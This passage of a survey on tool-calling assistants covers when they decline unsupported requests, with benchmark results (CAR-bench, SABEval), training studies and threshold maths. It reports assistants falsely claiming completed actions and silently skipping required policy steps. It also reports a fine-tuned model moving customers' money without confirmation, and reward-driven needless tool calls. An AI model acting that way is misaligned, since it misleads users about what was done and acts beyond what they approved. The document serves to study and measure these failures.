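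The published version has 100 ordinary tasks, 50 ambiguous ones and 90 impossible ones. Kirmayr and colleagues made the impossible tasks by removing a tool, a parameter or a result that an ordinary task requires. For example, when a driver wants to change the destination to Paris, the route search might run but return "unknown" instead of a list of routes.

The assistant passes if it admits what it cannot do, makes no invalid calls and breaks no policy. The model that plays the driver is told what is missing and judges whether the assistant has admitted it.

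In an example on the CAR-bench website, a driver asks for the sunroof to be half open. A policy allows this only if the sunshade is fully open, but the tool that moves the sunshade is missing. The assistant checks the sunshade, sees that it is closed, opens the sunroof anyway and tells the driver that the sunshade is now fully open.

Unlike in the usual near miss, the sunroof tool does exactly what the driver asked. The task is impossible only because the policy requires another step that the assistant cannot carry out. CAR-bench therefore tests whether an assistant checks every step a request involves and whether it recognises that a tool is missing.

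### Success in all three trials

Kirmayr and colleagues run each task three times, because a model that declines correctly once may not do so the next time. Their main measure, Pass^3, is the share of tasks on which all three trials succeed, while Pass@3 is the share on which at least one does. An assistant that succeeds once on one task and three times on another has a Pass@3 of 100% and a Pass^3 of 50%.

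These are the results from the version of July 2026:

| Model | Impossible tasks, single trial | Impossible tasks, at least one of three (Pass@3) | Impossible tasks, all three (Pass^3) | Ordinary tasks, all three (Pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 82% | 60% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74% | 81% | 57% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 74% | 52% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 71% | 48% | 80% |
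| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 45% | 31% | 57% |
| xLAM-2 32B | 24% | 32% | 11% | 26% |

GPT-5 succeeded in all three trials on 60% of the impossible tasks, failed in all three on 18%, and had mixed results on the remaining 22%. If every task had been equally hard, with a 74% chance of success per trial, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all three trials on only about 41% of them (0.74³). The failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and a team could find many of them by testing each task a few times.

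When Kirmayr and colleagues first published their results in January 2026, Pass^3 on impossible tasks had levelled off at about 60%. Claude Opus 4.6, which they added later, was the best model overall and far ahead on ordinary tasks, but it was behind GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and its own predecessor on impossible ones. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that success at carrying out tasks does not predict success at declining them.

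The models also failed in different ways. Kirmayr and colleagues examined tasks that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had failed at least once in five trials. In about 40% of its failures on impossible tasks, GPT-4.1 claimed to have done something it had no means of doing. GPT-5 more often skipped a required step, such as checking the weather before opening the sunroof, without mentioning it, which accounted for about 70% of its failures. A driver would find a skipped step harder to notice than a false claim, since everything the assistant says may be true.

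In a separate check with five trials per task, errors by the simulated driver caused all of GPT-5's failures on eight of the 90 impossible tasks. Even a perfect assistant might therefore score below 100%.

### Systems built for CAR-bench

In July 2026, the CAR-bench organisers held a competition with a set of tasks that the entrants had not seen. Three entrants later described their systems, which leave the language model unchanged and add instructions or checks around it.

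*TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) gives the assistant written guidance for each type of operation, such as controlling the windows. A language model writes this guidance by comparing successful and failed attempts, and the assistant loads the parts that seem relevant at every turn. In one task, a driver with fogged windows asks for the front defroster. A policy requires the assistant to raise the fan speed first, but the fan tool is missing. Without the guidance, GPT-5.5 switched on the defroster and did not mention the fan. With the guidance, it explained that it could not adjust the fan and so could not switch on the defroster.

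The benchmark counts only the second response as correct, although the first driver ended up with a working defroster and the second with fogged windows. This scoring is reasonable if the policy exists for safety, but a manufacturer should decide for each policy whether a missing step should block the whole request.

*Policy as Code* (Matveev, September 2026) uses ordinary software for the checks, so the model cannot skip them. The model writes a short program that calls the tools, and the system looks up each tool the program needs in the current list. If a tool returns "unknown", the program can store the value, but the system stops the program as soon as it tries to use that value. The assistant then tells the driver that the information is missing.

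In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (August 2026), Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic have the model draft a reply, then run 25 automatic checks on it. One check compares the claims in the reply with the calls the assistant has made, so "I have closed all windows" fails if the assistant never closed them. Another prevents false rejections by responding to a draft reply that something is impossible with a check of whether the assistant has tried the tool that would look up the necessary information.

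These systems did very well on the public tasks. Without added guidance, GPT-5.5 had a Pass^3 of 73.5% on the impossible tasks, compared with 60% for GPT-5, although the sets of tasks were not identical. With Wu and colleagues' guidance, its Pass^3 was about 94% or 95% on every type of task. Matveev's system scored 96.0% on 50 impossible tasks using gpt-oss-120b, which had a Pass^3 of 37% in Kirmayr and colleagues' tests.

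The hidden tasks gave lower scores. They cover all three types of task:

| System | Language model | Pass^3 on the 30 hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | gpt-oss-120b | 13.3% |
| Matveev | gpt-oss-120b | 60.0% |
| Matveev | GPT-5.5 | 60.0% |
| Organisers' baseline | GPT-5.6-Sol | 50.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Sol | 70.0% |
| Bouchekir and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.3% |

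Wu and colleagues used the public tasks, including those meant for testing, to write their guidance, so their public scores do not show how well the guidance works on new tasks. The hidden tasks also seem harder, since even the baseline with the newer GPT-5.6-Sol scored below GPT-5.5's 59.9% on the public ones. With only 30 tasks, the ten-point gap between the two best systems amounts to three tasks.

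Only Bouchekir and colleagues give a separate hidden-set result for impossible tasks. Their assistant succeeded in all three trials on seven of the ten tasks, and in two of three trials on the rest. This was the system's best category, which they explain by noting that software can look up whether an identifier or argument is valid but cannot determine whether the assistant should have asked a question. The checks used about 362,000 tokens (pieces of text) per trial, compared with 82,000 for the baseline.

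The same limit applies to near misses. Checking the list of tools catches an assistant that tries to use a missing `recall_payment` tool, but not one that uses `transfer_money` instead and makes a second payment.

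## Why models act on requests that only resemble a supported one

A customer who writes "Take back the £200 I sent Amira from my current account" supplies every detail that `transfer_money` needs. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* that models are much more likely to call a tool that does not serve the user's goal when the details in the request can fill the tool's parameters. They call this tendency structural alignment bias.

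In the main example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, but the only available tool checks for discounts on Nintendo Switch games. The tool needs a game title and a region, and the request contains both. Structural alignment means this kind of one-to-one match between all the details in a request and all the parameters of a tool.

### Requests paired with sibling tools

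Liu, Lin and colleagues built a dataset, SABEval, in which every request fits the tool's parameters but no tool can fulfil it:

1. They took tools from BFCL and another test, ACEBench, and turned each into a template by replacing its subject with a placeholder. One template finds the profile of an athlete in any sport.
2. They filled the placeholder with alternatives that exclude each other, such as basketball and cricket. This produced sibling tools with the same parameters but different purposes.
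3. GPT-4o wrote at least five requests for each tool, all of which name the subject and supply every parameter.
4. They paired requests for one tool with a sibling, so that a question about a basketball player might come with the cricket tool.

The dataset has 5,050 cases, made from 101 templates with ten sibling pairs per template and five requests per pair. Any tool call is an error. Liu, Lin and colleagues also made versions with one to four extra parameters, and requests that supply the extra details. The table shows how often five models began their response with a tool call.

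| Model | Randomly chosen tool | Sibling tool | Sibling tool, four extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.16% | 40.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.04% | 34.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.04% | 41.9% | 90.4% |
| ToolACE-2.5 8B | 0.12% | 40.7% | 71.5% |
| Watt-Tool 8B | 0.00% | 10.5% | 40.0% |

A test that pairs requests with tools at random would suggest that these models almost never make this mistake. The gap between the first two columns reflects subject as well as parameters, because a sibling tool is also much closer to the request in subject than a random one. The last column is better evidence for the effect of parameters, since the subjects stay the same and only the number of matching details increases.

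### Changing one parameter

To test whether the fit causes the errors, Liu, Lin and colleagues kept each request the same and changed one parameter of the tool. They used the version of SABEval with one extra parameter. These are the error rates for three sizes of Qwen3:

| Change to the tool | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Add a parameter that the request does not fill | 46.2% | 50.2% | 55.4% |
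| Remove a parameter that the request fills | 26.1% | 35.3% | 41.5% |
| Replace a parameter with one that the request does not fill | 23.2% | 29.9% | 34.5% |

Replacing a parameter had the largest effect, but it also leaves the tool without a required detail, so a model might hold back only because it needs to ask for that detail. Removing a parameter leaves nothing to ask for, and it still cut the errors by between a third and a half. How well the request fits the tool therefore influences the decision, but it is not the only influence, because even with a replaced parameter the models called the wrong tool far more often than they called a random one.

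Shared wording is another possible explanation, since a tool that fits a request also tends to use similar words. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested this by moving details from the parameters into the tool's description. For example, a tool that recommends sandals and takes the customer's gender as a parameter became a tool that recommends men's sandals. Moving four parameters this way made the tools' text more similar to the requests, but the error rate of Qwen3 8B fell from 83% to 57%, so similar wording alone can't explain the errors.

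The bank should therefore include near misses that supply every detail `transfer_money` needs. The shorter "Take back the transfer I made this morning" is probably an easier test.

### Two competing pathways

Language models use attention heads to carry information from one part of a text to another. Liu, Lin and colleagues estimated how much each of these connections pushes a model towards calling a tool or refusing. They then compared these estimates with those for altered inputs, in which the tool either had the right purpose or no longer fitted the details.

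Two groups of connections in a model affect whether it calls a tool. The semantic pathway compares the tool's purpose with the user's goal and makes a call less likely when they differ. The structural pathway matches details in the request to the tool's parameters and makes a call more likely when they fit. When a model called the wrong tool, its structural pathway was stronger and its semantic pathway weaker than when it declined.

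The repair strengthens the semantic connections and weakens the structural ones, each by 10% to 50%, with the amounts chosen for each model. It changes very few connections (23 in each pathway for Qwen3 8B) and needs no further training. Liu, Lin and colleagues compared it with adding one sentence to the prompt that told the model to point out when no tool could be used. They tested both methods on tools they had not used to find the pathways.

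Averaged over the five models and all versions of SABEval, the repair lowered the error rate by 45.6 percentage points and the extra sentence lowered it by 11.2. For Qwen3 8B, the error rate on the basic version was 30.4% without any change, 19.9% with the sentence and 4.3% with the repair. With four extra parameters, the rates were 82.4%, 66.2% and 11.1%. The average understates how much the sentence can help, because the standard prompts of ToolACE and Watt-Tool already contain nearly the same instruction. Adding the sentence barely changed their error rates, while those of the three Qwen3 models fell by 14 to 25 points.

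The repair had little effect on ordinary tool calls in ACEBench. Qwen3 8B had the largest loss, four points on tasks that need a single tool, but it gained four points on tasks that need several. The repair requires changing a model's internal workings, so teams cannot use it on models available only through a company's servers.

Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on examples of correct refusals reduced its errors even further, to between 1.4% and 4.4%, though Liu, Lin and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model only on SABEval. Putting one such example in the prompt increased errors instead. When the example included a full tool definition, the error rate on the basic version rose from 30.4% to 63.7%.

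### How far the finding extends

All the models in these experiments are open, have at most 32 billion parameters and respond to a single request with a single tool available. For the main results, Liu, Lin and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers. In a smaller test with reasoning on, the error rate fell from 47.2% to 30.8% for the 8B model and from 50.8% to 29.2% for the 14B model. Size did not help, since the 32B model had the highest error rate of the four Qwen3 models.

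Two other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond SABEval. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) examines the 34 errors that three fine-tuned models made on BFCL's irrelevance questions. All were calls to a tool whose name or parameters overlapped with the question. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) tests larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by adding irrelevant functions to tasks that require several calls. For most models, the added functions that hurt performance most were those that shared variables with the functions the task needed. Because these tasks could be solved, the result shows that similar tools distract larger models, but not that the models fail to decline unsupported requests.

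### Training models to reason

Reasoning reduced errors on SABEval, but Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Trap* that it increased errors on a different test. They selected 296 tools and wrote requests that only those tools could fulfil, then withheld the tools. In one setting, the model had no tools, although the request named one, as in "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool". In the other, the only tool available was irrelevant. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the answers and counted an error if the tested model invented a tool, used the irrelevant one or answered the question directly.

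| Model and change | Errors with no tool | Errors with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to reason and then call tools | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to call tools without reasoning | 34.8% → 41.4% | 54.7% → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, replaced by a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning switched on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
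| Kimi K2 (a trillion parameters), replaced by its reasoning version | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The first two rows show the effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Yin and colleagues used the same data and reward in both cases and varied only the reasoning step. They conclude that the increase is mostly linked to reasoning. But the model that reasoned also learned the task better, with a final reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28. More successful training of any kind might have produced some of the extra errors, and ruling this out would require a comparison at equal reward.

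Training the same model only on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also raised both error rates, so the models were not just copying a habit of calling tools from their training examples. A general decline in following instructions is also unlikely to be the cause, because after the tool training with reasoning, the model's scores on two instruction-following tests fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

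Switching on Qwen3 8B's reasoning lowered its errors on SABEval but raised them in Yin and colleagues' study, most likely because the two tests count different things. SABEval counts only calls, so a model that rejects the wrong tool and then makes up an answer passes, whereas Yin and colleagues count the made-up answer as an error. Their instructions for the irrelevant-tool setting also told reasoning models to think first and then call functions if needed, which may have encouraged calls. A team that wants to know whether reasoning helps its assistant should therefore record wrong calls and made-up answers separately.

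Yin and colleagues also tried to correct the model trained to reason and call tools. Telling it not to use tools it had not been given reduced its error rate only slightly, from 90.2% to 87.5% when it had no tool and from 100% to 98.9% when it had an irrelevant one. Preference training lowered these rates to 55.8% and 71.4%, but the model's reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Ross and colleagues' preference training on When2Call had a similar drawback: the model declined more often but also missed more calls it should have made.

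### Calls to tools that do not exist

A model without a suitable tool may also invent one, such as `recall_payment`. In *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent*, Akash and Gupta used BFCL's multi-turn tasks to measure how often this happens in two model families. Five versions of Anthropic's Claude 4 models made 2,599 calls without inventing a tool. In the Qwen3 family, the share of invented tools was 0% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), rose to 1.87% at 14 billion and fell back to 0% at 32 billion.

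The Qwen3 models invented only 14 tools in 973 calls, so the exact pattern across sizes is uncertain. As a remedy, software checked each call against the list of tools. If the tool did not exist, the software returned a structured "tool not found" message and let the model try again. With this check, the models invented no tools in 945 calls. The message also seemed to work without a list of the valid names, but the evidence is 253 calls by one model, which would have included only three or four invented tools at the overall rate.

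The way a model calls its tools also matters. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) gave ten models 60 prompts designed to cause invalid calls and ran each prompt through two interfaces. The models invented 34 tools when they wrote calls as free text in JSON format, but three when the interface enforced the tools' definitions, all from the small models Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. With free text, the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 made invalid calls of some kind on 55% of the prompts, the same as Llama 3.1 8B.

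*ToolRLA* (2026) reports that invented tools fell from about 8% of calls to under 1%. It combined a full list of tools in the prompt, a check that returns an error message, and training examples in which a model recovers from such an error. The model also went through reinforcement learning in between, so the result does not show how much each measure contributed.

These checks take little effort and are worth having, but the model still has to respond well to the error message. If the bank's assistant gets an error message about `recall_payment`, it might call `transfer_money` instead of telling the customer that it can't recall payments.

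### Fit, training examples or rewards

Researchers offer three explanations for why models call unsuitable tools: the details in the request fit the tool, the training data contains too few refusals, or training rewards models for completing tasks. The first explains why a given model fails on one request and not on another, but not why the model learned to rely on that fit. Liu, Lin and colleagues did not determine whether this bias comes from general training or from training on tool calls.

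Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, tested the effect of training examples by fine-tuning Qwen3 4B on several data mixtures. They measured how often the model declined BFCL's irrelevance questions and how accurately it made ordinary calls. They also counted the times it paid, cancelled or refunded without the customer's confirmation in 547 tasks from an online shop.

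| Training data | Declined when the tool was irrelevant | Accuracy on ordinary calls | Unconfirmed actions in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 88.8% | 88.0% | 7 |
| With public examples, unfiltered | 95.8% | 31.4% | 37 |
| With standard refusals removed | 75.0% | 84.8% | 24 |
| The filtered data, plus refusals when a tool is missing | 75.0% | 87.0% | 42 |
| The filtered data, plus refusals of near misses | 89.6% | 86.7% | 64 |

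The unfiltered training data contained many stock phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...", and the model learned to refuse almost every request. After Kovalenko and Redchych filtered these out, every remaining public example contained a tool call, and the model called irrelevant tools more often than before fine-tuning. The tools it wrongly chose were similar to what the user needed, such as one for the internal rate of return when the question asked for the external rate.

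Adding 1,500 refusals of near misses to the training data helped on BFCL's irrelevance questions, but adding refusals for missing tools did not, because those questions always include a tool that looks plausible. Kovalenko and Redchych made the near misses by replacing a request's own tools with others on a similar topic, and kept only those that the original model had declined. The training therefore restored an ability that earlier fine-tuning had damaged, and did not clearly improve on the original model. The training also made the model much more likely to spend the customer's money without asking.

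Changing the number of refusals in the training data without regard to their kind may only make a model more or less willing to call tools. In *HobbyLM* (2026), a model with 500 million parameters declined 15.3% of questions for which no available tool was relevant. A different mixture of training data raised this to 90.7%, but the model's accuracy on simple tool calls fell from 22.7% to 0.7%.

Rewards can produce similar errors. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, which usually need a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need Python, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. In one experiment, every factual question began with a meaningless label that looked like a reference to a web index. When they later added the label to simple mathematics problems, the model's web search rate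 was 40.1%, compared with 0.9% without the label.

Penalising each call that another language model judged unnecessary reduced the rate to 0.2%, with or without the label. The examples were the same, so the change in reward must have caused the drop. When only the final answer counts, a useless search doesn't lower the model's reward, so training does little to discourage it. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer raised the number of tool calls by Qwen2.5 7B from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem.

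Labels that suggested Python did not make the model use Python unnecessarily on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to improve at the mathematics task during training. They think a model learns such a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. If so, a model could become more prone to this error as it becomes more capable.

These experiments show that either cause can be enough. Kovalenko and Redchych used no rewards, so training examples alone produced their model's extra calls to irrelevant tools. Yang and colleagues kept the examples the same and removed the useless searches by changing the reward. Neither cause easily explains the effect of Yin and colleagues' mathematics training, which contained no tool calls to imitate and no tasks that rewarded them. That training rewarded correct answers but never refusals, which may have made the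 model more inclined to give some answer.

These experiments changed the training of small open models only, so it is unknown which of the two causes matters more in the largest commercial models. For a team that fine-tunes its own model, the evidence is strongest for adding examples in which the model refuses near-miss requests whose details fit an available tool. The team should also include examples in which the model asks for confirmation, and check after training that it still asks before moving money.

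## Setting the threshold: coverage, risk and the cost of errors

If an assistant attaches a confidence score to its choice of action, its developers still have to pick the threshold. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors, but it also turns away customers whom the assistant could have helped. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe this trade-off with two quantities:

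- coverage = requests acted on ÷ all requests
- selective risk = errors among the requests acted on ÷ requests acted on

The errors in the second formula are false acceptances and wrong actions on supported requests. False rejections only lower the coverage, so an assistant can reach a very low risk by declining almost everything. If it declines everything, its risk is undefined, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, because there are no actions to divide by. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the central problem as finding the threshold that keeps risk within a limit while the system answers as many queries as possible.

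### The cost rule

The rule for deriving a threshold from the cost of errors goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Franc, Prusa and Voracek formally state the rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) as declining whenever the expected cost of acting exceeds the cost of declining, which is the best strategy.

For an assistant, let a right action earn 1, a wrong one cost k, and declining earn 0. If the chosen action is right with probability q, acting is worth on average

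q × 1 − (1 − q) × k = (1 + k)q − k

This is better than declining when it is above 0, which means when q > k/(1 + k).

| Cost of a wrong action (k) | Act when confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

If errors carry no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the system should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most tests of language models have this flaw. On nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. The paper proposes that each question should state a confidence target t and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points, which is the same threshold rule solved for the penalty.

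The rule changes if a false rejection does harm of its own. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of the rule for tool calls, with separate values for right calls, wrong calls, and correct and incorrect decisions not to call. If a false rejection carries a penalty of d and the other values stay the same, the threshold becomes k/(1 + k + d). For a customer whose card has been stolen, the penalty might be 1 for freezing the card by mistake and 8 for failing to freeze it, which lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/10.

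Subramani and colleagues also note that the values often depend on the tool and its arguments. The bank could therefore use a low threshold for balance checks and a high one for transfers. Separate thresholds can also help when the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off in that case, and that a threshold for each class worked better on satellite and aerial images.

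Many teams will find it hard to put a number on k. Geifman and El-Yaniv make this point about a self-driving car that must decide when to hand control back to the driver. A team can instead limit selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise risk. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which ranks requests by their probability of error and acts on those below a cut-off. The approaches differ only in where they place the cut-off. If many requests sit exactly at the cut-off, the strategy may have to choose among them at random.

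This cut-off is easy to set too strictly. Selective risk is an average, so a 5% limit on it does not require 95% confidence on every request. The assistant can act on some requests with a 10% chance of error if it is nearly certain about most of the others.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are unmatched. Without a threshold, it acts on all 1,000. It chooses the right action for 855 of the 900 supported requests and the wrong one for the other 45. Any action on an unmatched request is also wrong, so it makes 145 errors. The table compares this with two thresholds. The net value is the number of right actions minus k times the number of wrong ones.

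| | No threshold | Middle threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests acted on | 1,000 | 860 | 600 |
| Right | 855 | 830 | 597 |
| Wrong | 145 | 30 | 3 |
| Coverage | 100% | 86% | 60% |
| Selective risk | 14.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Net value if k = 1 | 710 | **800** | 594 |
| Net value if k = 9 | −450 | 560 | **570** |

If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, the middle threshold is clearly best. If it does nine times as much harm, the strict threshold is best by a narrow margin, and having no threshold is worse than switching the assistant off.

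The cost rule explains why the second result is so close. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 260 requests, of which the assistant gets 233 right, or 89.6%. With k = 9, acting is worthwhile only above 90%, and these requests fall slightly below that. The two thresholds have equal value at k = 233/27, or about 8.6. A manager who prefers the strict threshold is therefore treating each error as at least 8.6 times as bad as a right action is good, even if they can't say exactly how bad an error is.

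Removing the threshold adds another 140 requests, and the system gets only 25 of them right. This would be worthwhile only if k were below 0.22. A threshold between the middle and strict ones might do better than either when k = 9, since some of the 260 requests are presumably safer than others.

For a given k, the same calculation can be done from coverage and risk alone. The net value per request is coverage × (1 − (1 + k) × risk), which is negative once the risk exceeds 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% for k = 1 and 10% for k = 9.

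### Applying the rule to language models

The rule only works if the score is close to the real probability of being right. Subramani and colleagues tested it on 750 requests for 50 tools. They compared the probability that a language model assigned to its own call with a score from MICE, a small trained classifier. The classifier also considers how similar the final call is to what the model's earlier layers would have written. These are the average values per request for Llama 3 8B, where an assistant that never acts scores 0:

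| Cost of a wrong call | Threshold | Model's own probability | MICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.351 | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.100 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −0.323 | 0.024 |

When errors do little harm, the choice of score hardly matters. When they do serious harm, applying the rule to the model's own probability was worse than never acting, because the model gave many wrong calls too high a probability. Even the better score was only slightly better than never acting. All the requests were meant for one of the tools, so these figures don't include false acceptances.

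A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, but with a threshold of 0.5 the model might then decline very few requests. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems.

Another option is to state the required accuracy in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Earlier researchers tried to train this behaviour with a penalty of p/(1 − p) for wrong answers, where p was the target in the prompt, but the model behaved almost identically whatever the target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the training method, which compares several responses to the same question and divides their rewards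 by their standard deviation. If the responses include only wrong answers and refusals, for example, this division gives a penalty of 9 the same effect as a penalty of 1.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled the rewards so that very large penalties did not dominate the training. They then tested a four-billion-parameter model on eight sets of questions. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its average accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. That was still about nine points below the highest target, so a bank using such a model would have to measure the risk itself.

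### The lowest risk possible at a given coverage

Unmatched requests limit how low the risk can go. If they make up a share p of all requests, then only 1 − p can have a right action. An assistant with a coverage c above 1 − p must therefore act on some unmatched requests, at least c − (1 − p) of the total. Dividing by the coverage gives

selective risk ≥ 1 − (1 − p)/c

If 10% of requests match no supported action, the risk is at least 10% at full coverage and at least 5.3% at 95% coverage. This minimum falls to zero at 90% coverage. In the worked example, the risk without a threshold is 14.5%. Ten of those percentage points are unavoidable at full coverage, so a better model for choosing between the four actions could remove only the other 4.5.

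The floor matters when managers set a target for how many requests the assistant should handle. If 10% of requests are unmatched and the bank wants a risk of at most 1%, coverage cannot exceed 0.90/0.99, or 90.9%. A target of 95% would force the assistant to make more errors than the bank allows. The fantasy cricket chatbot is a more extreme case, because about 68% of its test requests were out of scope. If it acted on half of all the test requests, at least 36% of its actions would be wrong, even with a perfect ranking. Adding supported actions is the only way to raise the coverage limit at a given risk, because it turns some unmatched requests into matched ones.

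### Rare unmatched requests and false alarms

The share of unmatched requests also determines how often the assistant is right when it declines. Consider a detector that catches 90% of unmatched requests and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. These are the results for 10,000 requests with two different shares:

| | 30% unmatched | 1.5% unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched requests | 3,000 | 150 |
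| Correctly flagged | 2,700 | 135 |
| Supported requests | 7,000 | 9,850 |
| Wrongly flagged | 350 | about 493 |
| Precision | 89% | about 22% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but in the second, nearly four out of five customers it turns away had asked for something the bank supports. To restore precision to 89%, the bank would have to cut the share of supported requests it wrongly flags from 5% to about 0.18%. The same effect contributed to BLINKout's low F1 on the NILK sample, where only 1.5% of mentions had no entry.

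A detector with 22% precision can still be useful. It prevents 135 false acceptances but causes 493 false rejections. Suppose a wrong action does k times as much harm as a right one does good. If the assistant would have handled all the supported requests correctly, the detector is worthwhile when 135k is more than 493, so k must be above about 3.7. A bank might accept this for transfers but not for balance checks. If 30% of requests are unmatched, the detector is worthwhile once k is above 0.13.

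A threshold chosen on a test set can therefore be wrong for real traffic, since testers often include a far higher share of unmatched requests than customers send. Scores that estimate the probability of a match need adjusting for the same reason. Suppose a score of 80% is accurate on a test set with 30% unmatched requests. The odds of a match are then 4 to 1, compared with 7 to 3 for an average request in the test, so the evidence in the request raises the odds by a factor of about 1.7. In traffic with 1.5% unmatched requests, the average odds are about 66 to 1, and the same evidence raises them to about 113 to 1, or 99%. A bank with a threshold of 90% would decline this request using the unadjusted score but act on it using the adjusted one. The adjustment is valid only if supported and unmatched requests each look the same in the test as in real traffic.

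### Comparing systems across thresholds

A team can compare two systems before choosing a threshold by drawing a risk–coverage curve for each, which shows how selective risk changes with coverage as the threshold falls. The three columns of the worked example are points on such a curve, with a risk of 0.5% at 60% coverage, 3.5% at 86% and 14.5% at 100%.

The curve shows the error at a chosen coverage, or the coverage possible at a chosen error. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares confidence scores for language models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When Qwen-7B checked its own answers, the error at 80% coverage was 27.1%, compared with 36.9% for a baseline score. At an error of 10%, the model could answer 46.3% of the questions with the self-check, but only 0.9% with the baseline. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the self-check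 reduced the error at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another simple baseline did better, with 37.5%. A team should therefore compare curves on its own requests.

Researchers often reduce the risk–coverage curve to one number, the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. Franc and colleagues describe AURC as the expected risk at a coverage chosen uniformly at random.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticise AURC for giving far too much weight to high-confidence errors. They show that it can give a better score to a system that is both less accurate and worse at ranking its errors below its right answers. This happens in a small example with ten requests, where system A makes two errors, on its most and least confident choices, and system B makes three, on its fourth, fifth and sixth most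 confident.

| Requests acted on, most confident first | Risk, system A | Risk, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | 17% | 50% |
| 7 | 14% | 43% |
| 8 | 13% | 38% |
| 9 | 11% | 33% |
| 10 | 20% | 30% |
| **Average (AURC)** | **30.3%** | **25.9%** |

System A is more accurate than system B (80% compared with 70%). It also ranks its choices slightly better. If we pick one right and one wrong choice at random, the right one has the higher score 50% of the time for A and 43% for B. A has the lower risk at every coverage of 50% or more. But B has the better AURC, because A's highest-scoring choice is wrong, which makes A's risk 100% at the lowest coverage and 50% at the next.

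*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact weight of each error in AURC. If a request scores higher than a share G of all requests, an error on it counts −ln(1 − G) times as much as it would in the ordinary error rate. The weight is 0.69 for a request in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one that scores higher than 99% of the others. The paper also shows that estimates of AURC from a limited sample are generally biased, although the bias disappears as the sample grows.

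Traub and colleagues propose replacing selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of errors by all requests, including those the system declines. The area under this curve is called AUGRC. In the example, it is 11% for system A and 18% for system B, so it ranks A first. The weight of an error now rises in proportion to its place in the ranking, so an error at the very top counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. For large samples,

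AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

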